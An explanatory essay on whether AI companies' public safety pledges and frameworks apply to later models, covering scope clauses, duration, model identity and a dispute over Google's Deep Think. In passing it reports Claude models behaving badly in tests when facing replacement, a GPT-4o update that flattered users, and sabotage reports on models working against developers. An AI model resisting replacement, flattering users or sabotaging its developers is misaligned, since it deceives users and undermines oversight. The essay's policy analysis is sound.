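# Whether AI Companies' Commitments Carry Over to Later Models

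## Promises by AI companies and the succession of models

AI companies make public safety promises, such as to test a model before release, forbid certain uses of it, or withhold it if it proves too dangerous. They also replace their models every few months, so most of these promises soon concern models that did not exist when the company made them. One example comes from the policy log of Anthropic (2023), which develops the Claude models. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic promised a "sabotage risk report" for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Such a report assesses the danger that a model might work against the people who run it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and published the promised report on 10 February.

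A commitment is a public statement by a company that it will or will not do something. It may or may not be binding. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, and a successor model is one that the same company releases, or starts to use internally, after making the commitment. Anthropic wrote its promise with successor models in mind and kept it the first time it was tested. Other cases are harder, partly because it is not always clear when one model has succeeded another.

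### How one model replaces another

Developers create a model through a training run that lasts weeks or months. They feed a neural network enormous amounts of text and other data and adjust its internal numbers, called weights. They then train it further to follow instructions, use tools and refuse some requests. Along the way they save copies of the weights, called snapshots, and the company picks one to test and release.

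The product name that customers see can refer to different snapshots of a model over time. Programmers can often request either a dated snapshot, which stays fixed, or the bare name, which the company can switch to a newer snapshot at any time. OpenAI kept the name GPT-4o when it changed the underlying model in April 2025, and when it withdrew the change within days after users complained that the model had begun to flatter them. Version numbers are not much more reliable, since a new number may mark a fresh training run or only more training on top of an old one, and companies often do not disclose which. When a company retires a model, it stops offering it, and customers have to move to a newer one. A promise about the retired model alone then no longer applies to any model on offer.

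Companies also use models internally before they sell them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages with different safeguards: isolated test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use the model, and protection against misuse once the public does. The middle stage can matter a great deal, because a company that has promised only to test "before release" could run a powerful model internally for months without breaking its promise. The public also doesn't always get the strongest model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a nonprofit and a panel of seven experts grade nine AI companies, describes how Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks on them without human guidance. The public received a successor with added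 safeguards, Fable 5, in June 2026.

Anthropic and OpenAI release new models every few months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 the following February, at intervals of ten to sixteen weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. Companies also revise their promises. METR's *Published company policies*, an index kept by a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists nine versions of Anthropic's main safety policy since September 2023. Five of those date from 2026, beginning with a complete rewrite in February. Anyone asking whether a promise still holds has to track changes to both the model and the text of the promise.

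### What companies promise, and to whom

AI companies' most ceremonious commitments are those they make to governments. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made a set of commitments to the Biden administration, which the White House published as a fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies agreed, among other things, to test the security of their systems before release, protect unreleased model weights and report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do. By the end of that year fifteen companies had made these commitments, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House (2024). The Biden administration has since left office, and its website is now an archive that is no longer updated.

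The second large pledge came out of the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen organisations from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. The UK government keeps the pledge on its website, where it last added signatories in February 2025. The signatories' main promise was to set out further commitments in a safety framework, a policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. Each was to publish its framework in time for the next summit, in France.

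On 29 September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord with President Trump, who called it "morally binding", as reported by Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, work with an outside auditor and have a committee of each board read the auditors' reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. They did not set deadlines until December. Each company is to hire its auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January, but Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

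A promise to have an auditor or a board committee applies to the company, so it carries over to new models without any special wording, though what the auditor must examine in each new model remains open. The accord also contains a promise about how models behave. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that the companies said they would work to keep their AI tools from hacking into systems "in unintended ways". A company has to meet that promise again with every release.

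Two smaller texts followed. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, promising shutdown mechanisms, but the French safety group CeSIA objected that the text lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). In December, several of the same companies accepted ten "Dumfries House Principles". The Ditchley Foundation, a private body, drafted the principles after a meeting called by King Charles (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

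A company writes its safety framework alone and publishes it on its website for the public. For large developers in California, this is no longer entirely voluntary. The state law SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a framework, follow it, and publish any change with a justification within thirty days (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The framework must also cover models that the company uses only internally, which closes part of the gap described above.

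Usage policies and licences have a narrower audience. A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a company's models. The company posts it online and customers accept it with the terms of service, so formally the customer makes most of the promises. Outsiders still tend to read a ban on weapons work, for example, as a statement of what the company itself will not support. A licence comes with models whose weights anyone can download, and it is addressed to whoever downloads them. Meta issued a separate licence with each generation of its Llama models, so the terms for one generation did not determine the terms for the next.

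Finally, companies make promises in passing, in the post that announces a model or in its system card, the report on tests, risks and safeguards released with it. These promises can be quite specific, as Anthropic's commitment on sabotage reports was. They are probably the easiest to forget, because each appears in a document about a single model that readers stop consulting once the next one arrives.

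### The if-then form of a safety framework

A typical safety framework requires specific safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of ability that the company describes in advance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces the relevant passages from a dozen companies, and OpenAI's is among the clearest. In biology and chemistry, a model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI must then have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it deploys the model. A model meets the "Critical" threshold if it could, for instance, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. In that case, the safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

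To apply such a rule, the company tests each model and tries to elicit its full capabilities, since a less thorough test would understate them. It then compares the results with the threshold. If the model has crossed the threshold, the company adds the safeguards, and if those safeguards are inadequate, many frameworks call for a halt.

Conditional promises suit a succession of models because the condition refers to an ability. The promise applies to any model that has the ability, so the company need not write a new one for each release. But the company must be able to test for the ability, and Anthropic found this difficult with Opus 4.6. Its policy at the time required a detailed case about the risks of misaligned goals once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and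 took more subjective judgement than it would like. It responded by promising sabotage reports under a second condition that is easier to test, namely that the new model clearly surpasses Opus 4.5.

Some frameworks lack either the "if" or the "then" of an if-then commitment. Of the twelve frameworks in METR's December 2025 comparison, nine contain capability thresholds, nine contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development. All twelve contain terms on how the company will update the document. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI that connects a breached threshold to a decision about deployment. The most systematic assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scores the twelve documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first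 with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The paper allows that low scores may be natural in so young a field, and it calculates that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. Its more serious criticism is that the wording is often so vague that it is difficult to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

METR's latest full count lists twelve companies with a safety framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The number more than doubled during 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), but nearly all of that growth came early in the year, around the deadline that the companies had accepted in Seoul. METR had already counted twelve in March. Of the other eight Seoul signatories, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists IBM and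 Samsung with narrower documents, and 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu with none. In the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, to publish a full framework. It also found none at DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, neither of which had signed in Seoul.

### Four questions to ask of any commitment

Whether a commitment reaches a successor model depends on four things, and Anthropic's promise about sabotage reports illustrates each of them.

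- Scope: which models, uses or periods do the words cover? Anthropic wrote "all future frontier models" above a certain level, which is about as broad as such wording gets.
- Identity of the model: does this release count as a new model for the purposes of the promise? Here somebody had to judge whether Opus 4.6 clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, and that somebody was Anthropic.
- Power to amend: who may change the promise, and by what procedure? Two weeks after publishing the report, Anthropic replaced the policy around it with a new version that has its own system of risk reports.
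- Enforcement: who can do something if the company breaks its word? METR published an outside review of the sabotage report in March 2026, but a reviewer can only criticise. A court or a regulator could do more, provided that some law gives it a handle.

The answers are independent. Suppose a company announces that an outside laboratory will check whether each new model it releases could help with biological weapons. The wording plainly covers future models, so the promise meets the requirement of scope. A year later, the company trains its current model further, which makes it far better at biology, and releases the result under the old name as an update. No laboratory checks it because the company doesn't consider it a new model. The promise's wording hasn't changed, but it fails on identity because the company treats the updated model as the old one.

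## Which models the wording of a pledge covers

Few real pledges cover future models as plainly as that imaginary one. Most apply to a limited group of models, and the company's definition of that group determines whether it grows, shrinks or becomes empty as new models arrive.

### Five kinds of scope clause

The narrowest pledges name a single model, which makes them easy to apply but means they don't cover later models. When Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it kept the model available to paying subscribers, but said in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it was not committing to do the same for every later model.

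A company can also define the models a pledge covers by their abilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was, in its own summary, a commitment not to train or deploy "models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. This kind of clause covers a successor as soon as it has the ability, whatever it is called. The clause can also take effect before the model exists. In November 2026, Anthropic declared one of its thresholds met because of what it expected from future models, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The weakness of such wording is that the description can be vague. Later that month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. "Advanced" has no definite meaning, and a pause in "general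 release" seems to permit internal use and release to selected customers.

Other clauses cover a model only if it outperforms some other model. Anthropic, for example, promised sabotage reports for models that clearly exceed Opus 4.5, which is a fixed baseline. A baseline such as "the best model available" changes every few months.

A company can instead cover every model it offers to the public on a given date, as Anthropic now does in its periodic risk reports. Nobody then has to judge how capable a model is, but a model released a day later isn't covered until the next date.

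Lastly, some promises concern the company's own conduct. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for instance, commits the company not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. A new model does not affect that promise. Some pledges, including those that companies made to the White House in 2023, combine several kinds of clause.

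### The two White House texts

The Biden administration published these pledges in two versions. The first seven companies agreed in July 2023 to the text in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. Officials announced a second round on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In that round, Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI agreed to a revised text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. Both versions contain the same eight commitments, but their scope clauses differ.

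In the July version, commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". A covered model would have to surpass models such as GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2. In the September version, it only has to be more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". The administration probably changed the clause because few of the eight new signatories were likely to build anything stronger than GPT-4, so much of the pledge would not have applied to them under the July wording.

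The scope clause restricts five of the eight commitments:

- red-teaming, in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses
- protecting unreleased model weights
- rewarding outsiders who report flaws
- marking AI-generated images and sound
- publishing reports on what models can and cannot do

The other three are promises to share information about risks, prioritize research on harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. They mention no particular models, so they bind the company whichever models it sells.

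Two of the five restricted commitments are narrower still. The red-teaming promise applies to "major public releases", and the reporting promise to "significant" ones. Neither covers a model that a company only uses internally, although the promise to protect weights does. The September version covers more models but adds qualifications that slightly reduce what companies promise for each. Red-teaming has to be consistent with privacy law and contractual obligations, and it has to address risks such as biological weapons only where they are relevant to the model's abilities and use.

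Even when a pledge covers a model, the company can release it whatever the tests show. Soon after the July announcement, Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had not explained how red-teaming results would affect release decisions. They also questioned how much force the pledges would have without legislation.

### A worked example

Both scope clauses contain the word "current" but give no date for it. The word could refer to the day the company signed or the day it releases a model.

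Suppose a single score measures a model's overall power. When a company signs a pledge, the best model in the industry scores 80 and the company's own best scores 60. The company then releases three models, which score 70, 85 and 90. Shortly before the third release, a rival releases a model that scores 95.

| Score of the new model | July text, "current" at signing | July text, "current" at release | September text, "current" at signing | September text, "current" at release |
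|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Not covered (below 80) | Not covered (below 80) | Covered (above 60) | Covered (above 60) |
| 85 | Covered (above 80) | Covered (above 80) | Covered (above 60) | Covered (above 70) |
| 90 | Covered (above 80) | Not covered (below 95) | Covered (above 60) | Covered (above 85) |

Under the July text, whether the company's most powerful model is covered depends on the date. Under the September text, the date makes no difference here because each model scores higher than the one before. It would matter if the company next released a cheaper model scoring 82, which is higher than the company's best score at signing (60) but lower than its best at the new model's release (90).

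There is a good case for reading the "frontier" in the July text as the frontier on the date of signing. The text lists products from July 2023, which can only describe the frontier at that time. This reading also suits the purpose of the pledge, since a model is no less useful to someone planning an attack because a rival has a stronger one. If the baseline moved as stronger models came out, only a company that took the lead would have to test its new model. The others could keep releasing powerful models without being bound by the five restricted commitments.

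The date of signing seems the better reading, though a company could make a respectable argument for the date of release, because "frontier" normally means something that moves and the list of products is only illustrative. If the baseline stays at GPT-4, the clause will also eventually cover nearly every model these companies make, including small and cheap ones. And a model may add little risk when a stronger one is already on the market. But that depends on how well the stronger model's developer has guarded it, and the words "major" and "significant" already exempt minor releases from testing and reporting.

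The example assumes that models can be ranked by overall power, but neither text contains a measure of this or names anyone to apply one. Because both clauses compare models by overall power, a model that is far better at biology than any other but weaker at most other tasks would fall outside both on either date.

### How long the White House pledges last

In both versions, the companies "intend" the commitments to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". A change of government does not end them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the pledges remained in effect after the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI.

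Several laws now overlap with the pledges. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that company safety frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. For the large American developers, SB 53 is the strongest candidate for a law that covers "substantially the same issues", but it is aimed at catastrophic risk, while the White House pledges also deal with bias, privacy, the protection of children and the marking of AI-generated images.

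It is also unclear whether a state or foreign law would count. In the preamble to the July text, the administration promised to pursue bipartisan legislation, which suggests it had a federal statute in mind. No such statute on frontier models exists yet. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive was still proposing an early outline of one (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

The September 2026 accord is not a regulation either, since the companies signed it voluntarily, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Washington is considering whether to give it legal force. Only five of the sixteen companies that made the White House pledges signed the accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. Even with legal force, it would not bind the other eleven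 unless Congress or the administration extended it to them.

On balance, the pledges have not lapsed as a whole for any signatory. A large developer subject to SB 53 could argue that the law has replaced parts of them, such as the promise to report on dangerous capabilities. That argument requires applying the duration clause to each commitment separately, but the clause refers to the commitments together. A signatory that trains no frontier models, such as Palantir, could not make this argument. The word "intend" also makes the pledges easier to abandon, because a company that dropped them tomorrow would be going back on a stated intention, which is less serious than breaking a promise to continue for a fixed term.

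### How well companies kept the White House pledges

Wang and colleagues examined whether each of the sixteen signatories had kept its eight commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and searched for evidence in each company's publications up to the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Ambiguous wording in the pledges was one of the main causes of disagreement.

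The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3% and Apple last with 13.3%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. Only the lower figure fits the scores of individual companies. Three companies met two of the three indicators, and the other two that scored above zero can have met only one each, so the average is 16.7%. The next weakest commitment was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34.4%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared information with the government. The best result was 92.2% for marking AI-generated images and sound, but it is inflated because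 companies that make no image or sound models received full marks.

These scores measure what companies have disclosed, which may be less than what they have done. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting required companies to publish anything. For security reasons, a company might well not disclose how it protects its weights.

Where an indicator concerned a particular model, the researchers scored the company's flagship, meaning its most capable or prominent model at the end of 2024. They chose it because the September text refers to each company's most advanced model and the July text names several flagships. They acknowledged that the texts might also cover other models.

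This was a practical choice, but it leaves the scope clause untested. If "current" means at the time of a model's release, the pledge did not cover the flagship of a July signatory that trailed the industry, and the study may have marked that company down for breaking a promise it had not made. A company could also earn full marks for one well-documented flagship and then release its next model without any tests. The study is good evidence of how companies treated the pledges in general, but weak evidence of whether they applied them to each new model.

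### The definition of frontier AI in the Seoul pledge

The pledge that the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced in May 2024 applies only to frontier AI, which it defines as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". It therefore covers a model that only equals the best, which the July text would not. Because "models" is plural, the pledge could also cover the model that scored 90 in the worked example. That model fell short of the rival's 95, but it could still match other models in the leading group.

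The Seoul text names no products and gives no date for its baseline. The natural reading is that a company must compare its model with the most advanced models at the time it applies the pledge, so the baseline moves. Signatories promise to set thresholds for severe risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below them. A company may set such a threshold at a fixed level of ability, but whether the pledge covers a model depends on what other companies have built. As the frontier advances, a model can cross the threshold and still lag too far behind to count as frontier AI. The pledge would then not apply to it, although the company's own safety framework might. The governments and companies do not seem to have addressed this problem.

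The timing of risk assessments also creates a practical problem. Signatories are to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training, when a company has to predict whether its model will reach the frontier.

The signatories also affirmed a list of current best practices that closely follows the eight White House commitments. Nine of the sixteen original Seoul signatories had already made those commitments in 2023, so they now hold similar promises with different wording about which models are covered. The difference could be large for Cohere, because the September text covers any Cohere model that improves on its predecessor, while the Seoul text covers only those that match the best in the world. Neither text replaces the other, so Cohere would have to follow the broader one to keep both.

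### Which models Anthropic's current policy covers

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since July 2026, requires a risk report every three to six months. Each report must cover all "in-scope models" as of a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic counts every model the public can use on that date. It also counts internal models if it has determined that they pose significantly greater risks than the models in an earlier report, either because they might work against their developers or because they might automate research. At a minimum, it must include any internal model it is deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

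For public models, this clause is simple and strong, because Anthropic has to include small updates and cheap models along with the flagship, whatever it calls them. Its weakness is timing. If Anthropic used all the time the policy allows, a model released the day after a coverage date might not be covered by a risk report for about seven months. Anthropic releases models often enough that a successor could be out by then. A model that improves only modestly on the last one is not covered until the next risk report, but the policy requires a separate analysis when Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

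Most internal models come into scope only once Anthropic has judged the risk, so their coverage depends heavily on the company's own assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows that the clause can cover a model without a public name. Its chapter on misalignment covers mainly Mythos 5 and a model called "Model 2", with a short separate section on other models.

The same policy makes a promise about safeguards that is meant to outlast any particular model. Where AI systems could significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain protections it calls ASL-3. These include filters that screen conversations for dangerous content, limits on who can be exempted from the filters, and security controls. The details may change, but the company commits to maintaining "equally or more robust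 measures over time".

This wording carries over well because it is tied to an ability that later models are likely to share and sets a definite minimum for the filters, which must be at least as robust as the first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. But equally robust filters do not guarantee equal safety, because a successor that knows far more about pathogens could give help that is more dangerous each time a filter fails. Anthropic expects to keep this risk low as well, but says it cannot guarantee that against attackers who keep adapting.

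The promise about robust measures also applies to only some of Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic extends protections of at least the same strength to models that could help create novel weapons, but it does not promise that safeguards in general will never weaken. For other measures described in a risk report, the company can either keep to the description or report noteworthy changes, and it "should make a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk.

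### A promise about every generation of models

On 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its models after replacing them. The pledge, in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), covers all publicly released models and, "moving forward", models deployed for significant internal use. It lasts "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". Anthropic's reasons were that some users value particular models, that researchers may want to study old ones, and that some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. Anthropic also considered it possible, though speculative, that models have interests of their own.

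Anthropic's pledge is unusually wide in scope. It covers any model the company releases publicly, so no one has to compare a new model with an old one or measure its abilities. The words "moving forward" probably exclude models that Anthropic had used only internally before November 2025. The pledge does not define "significant" internal use, and it does not cover the intermediate snapshots saved during training.

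Anthropic also promises that when it retires a model, it will interview the model about its development and use, record any preferences it has about future models, and keep a report of this alongside the model's weights. It does not promise to act on those preferences. It tried the procedure on Claude Sonnet 3.6, then carried out the first full retirement under the new terms with Opus 3 in January 2026.

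Preserving a model's weights is also different from keeping it available. Anthropic can bring an old model back, but it has not promised customers that it will. It said the cost of serving models rises roughly in line with their number, but described preserving the weights as a small, low-cost step. That low cost probably explains why it could make such a broad promise. Outsiders cannot easily check whether Anthropic is keeping the promise, since the files stay on its own systems.

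The main objection is that the commitment would end if Anthropic ceased to exist, and perhaps the only copies of many models would be lost with it. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, thezvi suggests that Anthropic could arrange for someone else to take over the weights and keep them until it is safe to release them.

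## When a new release counts as a new model

Whether a release counts as a new model or an update can matter a great deal when a company has promised to test its models, though it matters little for Anthropic's promise to preserve weights, which applies to every model it releases. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), a typical example, Google promised a risk assessment when it first made a new frontier model available outside the company. It promised another for a later version only if that version had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". If Google classed a release as a later version and saw neither change, it could rely on the old assessment.

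### Five possible tests

The simplest way to decide whether a release is a new model is to check whether it has a new name. Anyone can do this, but the company chooses the names. OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users but didn't change the model's name, so a duty to test models with new names would not have applied. The same duty would require a full round of tests if a company merely renamed an old model.

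Engineers might look at the training run instead, and call a model new only if its developer trained it from scratch. Further training would produce only a new version. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in February 2026, is a hard case for this test. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the model as "based" on Gemini 3 Pro and refers readers to the earlier model's card for its architecture and training data. But Google reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro "significantly outperforms" Gemini 3 Pro on a range of benchmarks. If Google made it by training Gemini 3 Pro further, as the card suggests, this test would treat the two as one model.

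A rule could also count the computing power the developer has added in training. That would catch a long second round of training, but not improvements from letting a model work longer on each answer. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes one such improvement, Deep Think, as an optional setting that improves problem-solving while the model is running. On ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of unfamiliar logic puzzles, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1%. A preview of Deep Think scored 45.1% but cost a hundred times as much to run, according to *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*. If Deep Think was only a setting, the gain required no extra training.

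Measuring capability directly avoids these problems, because it doesn't matter how the developer achieved the improvement. But a model can become more harmful without becoming more capable. The GPT-4o update is also an example of this, since the problem was how the model treated people, not any new skill. A company could also weaken a model's refusals, so that it answers dangerous questions it was already able to answer but used to refuse.

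The last criterion is whether the risk has changed. This is closest to the purpose of testing, but it is somewhat circular, because the company has to estimate the risk to decide whether to assess it. Suppose a new version does no better than the old one on a quick biology quiz, but can now use software tools to plan laboratory work. If the quiz doesn't involve tools, the company will conclude that nothing has changed and skip the full assessment that would have shown otherwise.

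### The choice of baseline

All of these tests compare a release with an earlier model, and the choice of that baseline can matter more than the choice of test. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contained an unusually precise rule. Anthropic would first run a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. If it was not, the policy required no further testing.

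Anthropic defined "notably more capable" mainly as a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods. If a developer doubles the computing power and also finds a method that gets the same results from half as much, effective compute rises fourfold. Anthropic planned to estimate the increase from performance. A model would have four times the effective compute of another if it did as well on relevant tasks as the other would have done with four times the training compute. Anthropic acknowledged that how to measure effective compute was an open research question.

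Suppose a company has fully assessed one model, and each later release has 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. The table shows how the fourfold rule works with two baselines.

| Release | Increase over its predecessor | Increase over the last assessed model | Full assessment under Anthropic's rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times | No |
| 2 | 1.5 times | 2.25 times | No |
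| 3 | 1.5 times | 3.4 times | No |
| 4 | 1.5 times | 5.1 times | Yes |
| 5 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times (release 4 is now the baseline) | No |

If Anthropic compared each release only with its predecessor, a series of 50% increases in effective compute would never trigger a full assessment, even though the eighth release would have about 26 times the effective compute of the last fully tested model. Anthropic instead compares each release with the last fully tested model, so small increases compound until they reach the fourfold limit. If each release has *r* times the effective compute of the one before, a full assessment is due at the first release *n* for which *r*ⁿ is at least 4. That is the second release if each one doubles effective compute, and the eighth if each adds 20%.

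Even with the better baseline, the third release has 3.4 times the effective compute of the last assessed model and is released without a full assessment. Anthropic allowed for this by including in each assessment an informal forecast of how further training before the next round would affect the results.

Under the policy, a model also counted as notably more capable once six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated, because Anthropic had no way to measure their effect more precisely. If releases come ten to sixteen weeks apart, as Anthropic's Opus models did between May 2025 and February 2026, this time limit applies at the second or third release. In the example, that is before effective compute has risen fourfold, so the time limit may well have mattered more in practice than the compute threshold.

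The first version of the policy set the interval at three months. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late and that its definition of the interval was ambiguous. It extended the interval to six months, saying the shorter one had led to rushed tests. The change was reasonable, but it doubled how long a model could keep improving before another full assessment was due.

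Anthropic kept the fourfold rule until it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now relies on periodic risk reports and on a separate analysis, which it must produce for any public model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. This comparison also prevents a series of small steps from going unnoticed indefinitely. But the policy sets no number for "significantly", and Anthropic decides when it applies. In the example, the company could reasonably call the second release significantly more capable than the assessed model, or wait until the fourth. The fourfold rule was a weaker check than it appears, because outsiders could not easily calculate a model's effective compute. The periodic reports now cover any public model that the comparison misses.

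### Gemini 3 Deep Think

Google's rule had no such number, and in February 2026 a dispute arose over its meaning. On 12 February, Google released an updated Deep Think. Google's announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, reported a score of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, almost twice that of the earlier Deep Think preview and 2.7 times that of Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) explained how the company ran the benchmarks but contained no safety results.

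In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher reports that the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations for Deep Think. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group followed up, Google added that it had conducted "additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

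Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February. It scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, according to TechInformed's *Google rolls out Gemini 3.1 Pro preview*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that the updated Deep Think was a way of running this new model. Subscribers had therefore been using an unannounced model for a week under the name of a setting for the old one. By Mowshowitz's account, Google corrected its initial statement and took the position that its framework did not require a new assessment, but that it had run additional tests and would share them shortly.

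Google's corrected position has some support in the framework, which says the company need not repeat the steps of an assessment "where a previous risk assessment is still appropriate". A high score on logic puzzles also doesn't show that a model is better at making weapons. But the framework called for a further assessment when performance increased materially, and it listed reasoning among the general abilities that Google would monitor for such increases. A jump to 84.6% from either 31.1% or 45.1% is hard to describe as anything other than a material increase.

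Google had also given Deep Think separate attention before. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) covered an earlier version, which triggered an early warning about weapons of mass destruction, according to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*. When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro, it held back the first Gemini 3 version of Deep Think for further safety testing, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* noted at the time. The framework probably required a further assessment in February. Google may have carried one out before launch, since the dispute was partly about what it had published.

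Google DeepMind reported mostly reassuring results from a full evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro that focused on Deep Think. The model had not reached any of the framework's critical capability levels. In cybersecurity it had passed the threshold for an early alert, as Gemini 3 Pro had, and Deep Think performed worse than the ordinary mode when Google accounted for running costs. But some results had changed noticeably, which Google could not have learned from its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro. The average score on a set of AI research tasks rose from 1.04 to 1.27 on a scale adjusted for human performance. In tests of awareness of its own situation, the model succeeded almost every time on three challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently.

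While people still believed that Deep Think was running on the old model, Noam Brown of OpenAI argued that the critics were missing the real problem. He said that a model's capability depends on how much computing power it uses to answer, and that anyone willing to spend enough could already get more out of existing models than Deep Think offered. He concluded that companies should test each model at a high level of spending from the start, say $1,000 per problem, so that a later setting that only uses more computing power would not need a new assessment. Mowshowitz replied that this works only if outsiders could have built an equally good system themselves. If Google's method got more from the same money than theirs, it needed its own tests. He added that packaging the method for ordinary users also increases what a malicious person can do in practice. Both arguments seem right, and together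 they favour testing models with generous computing budgets and good tools before the first release, then testing again if the company finds a better method.

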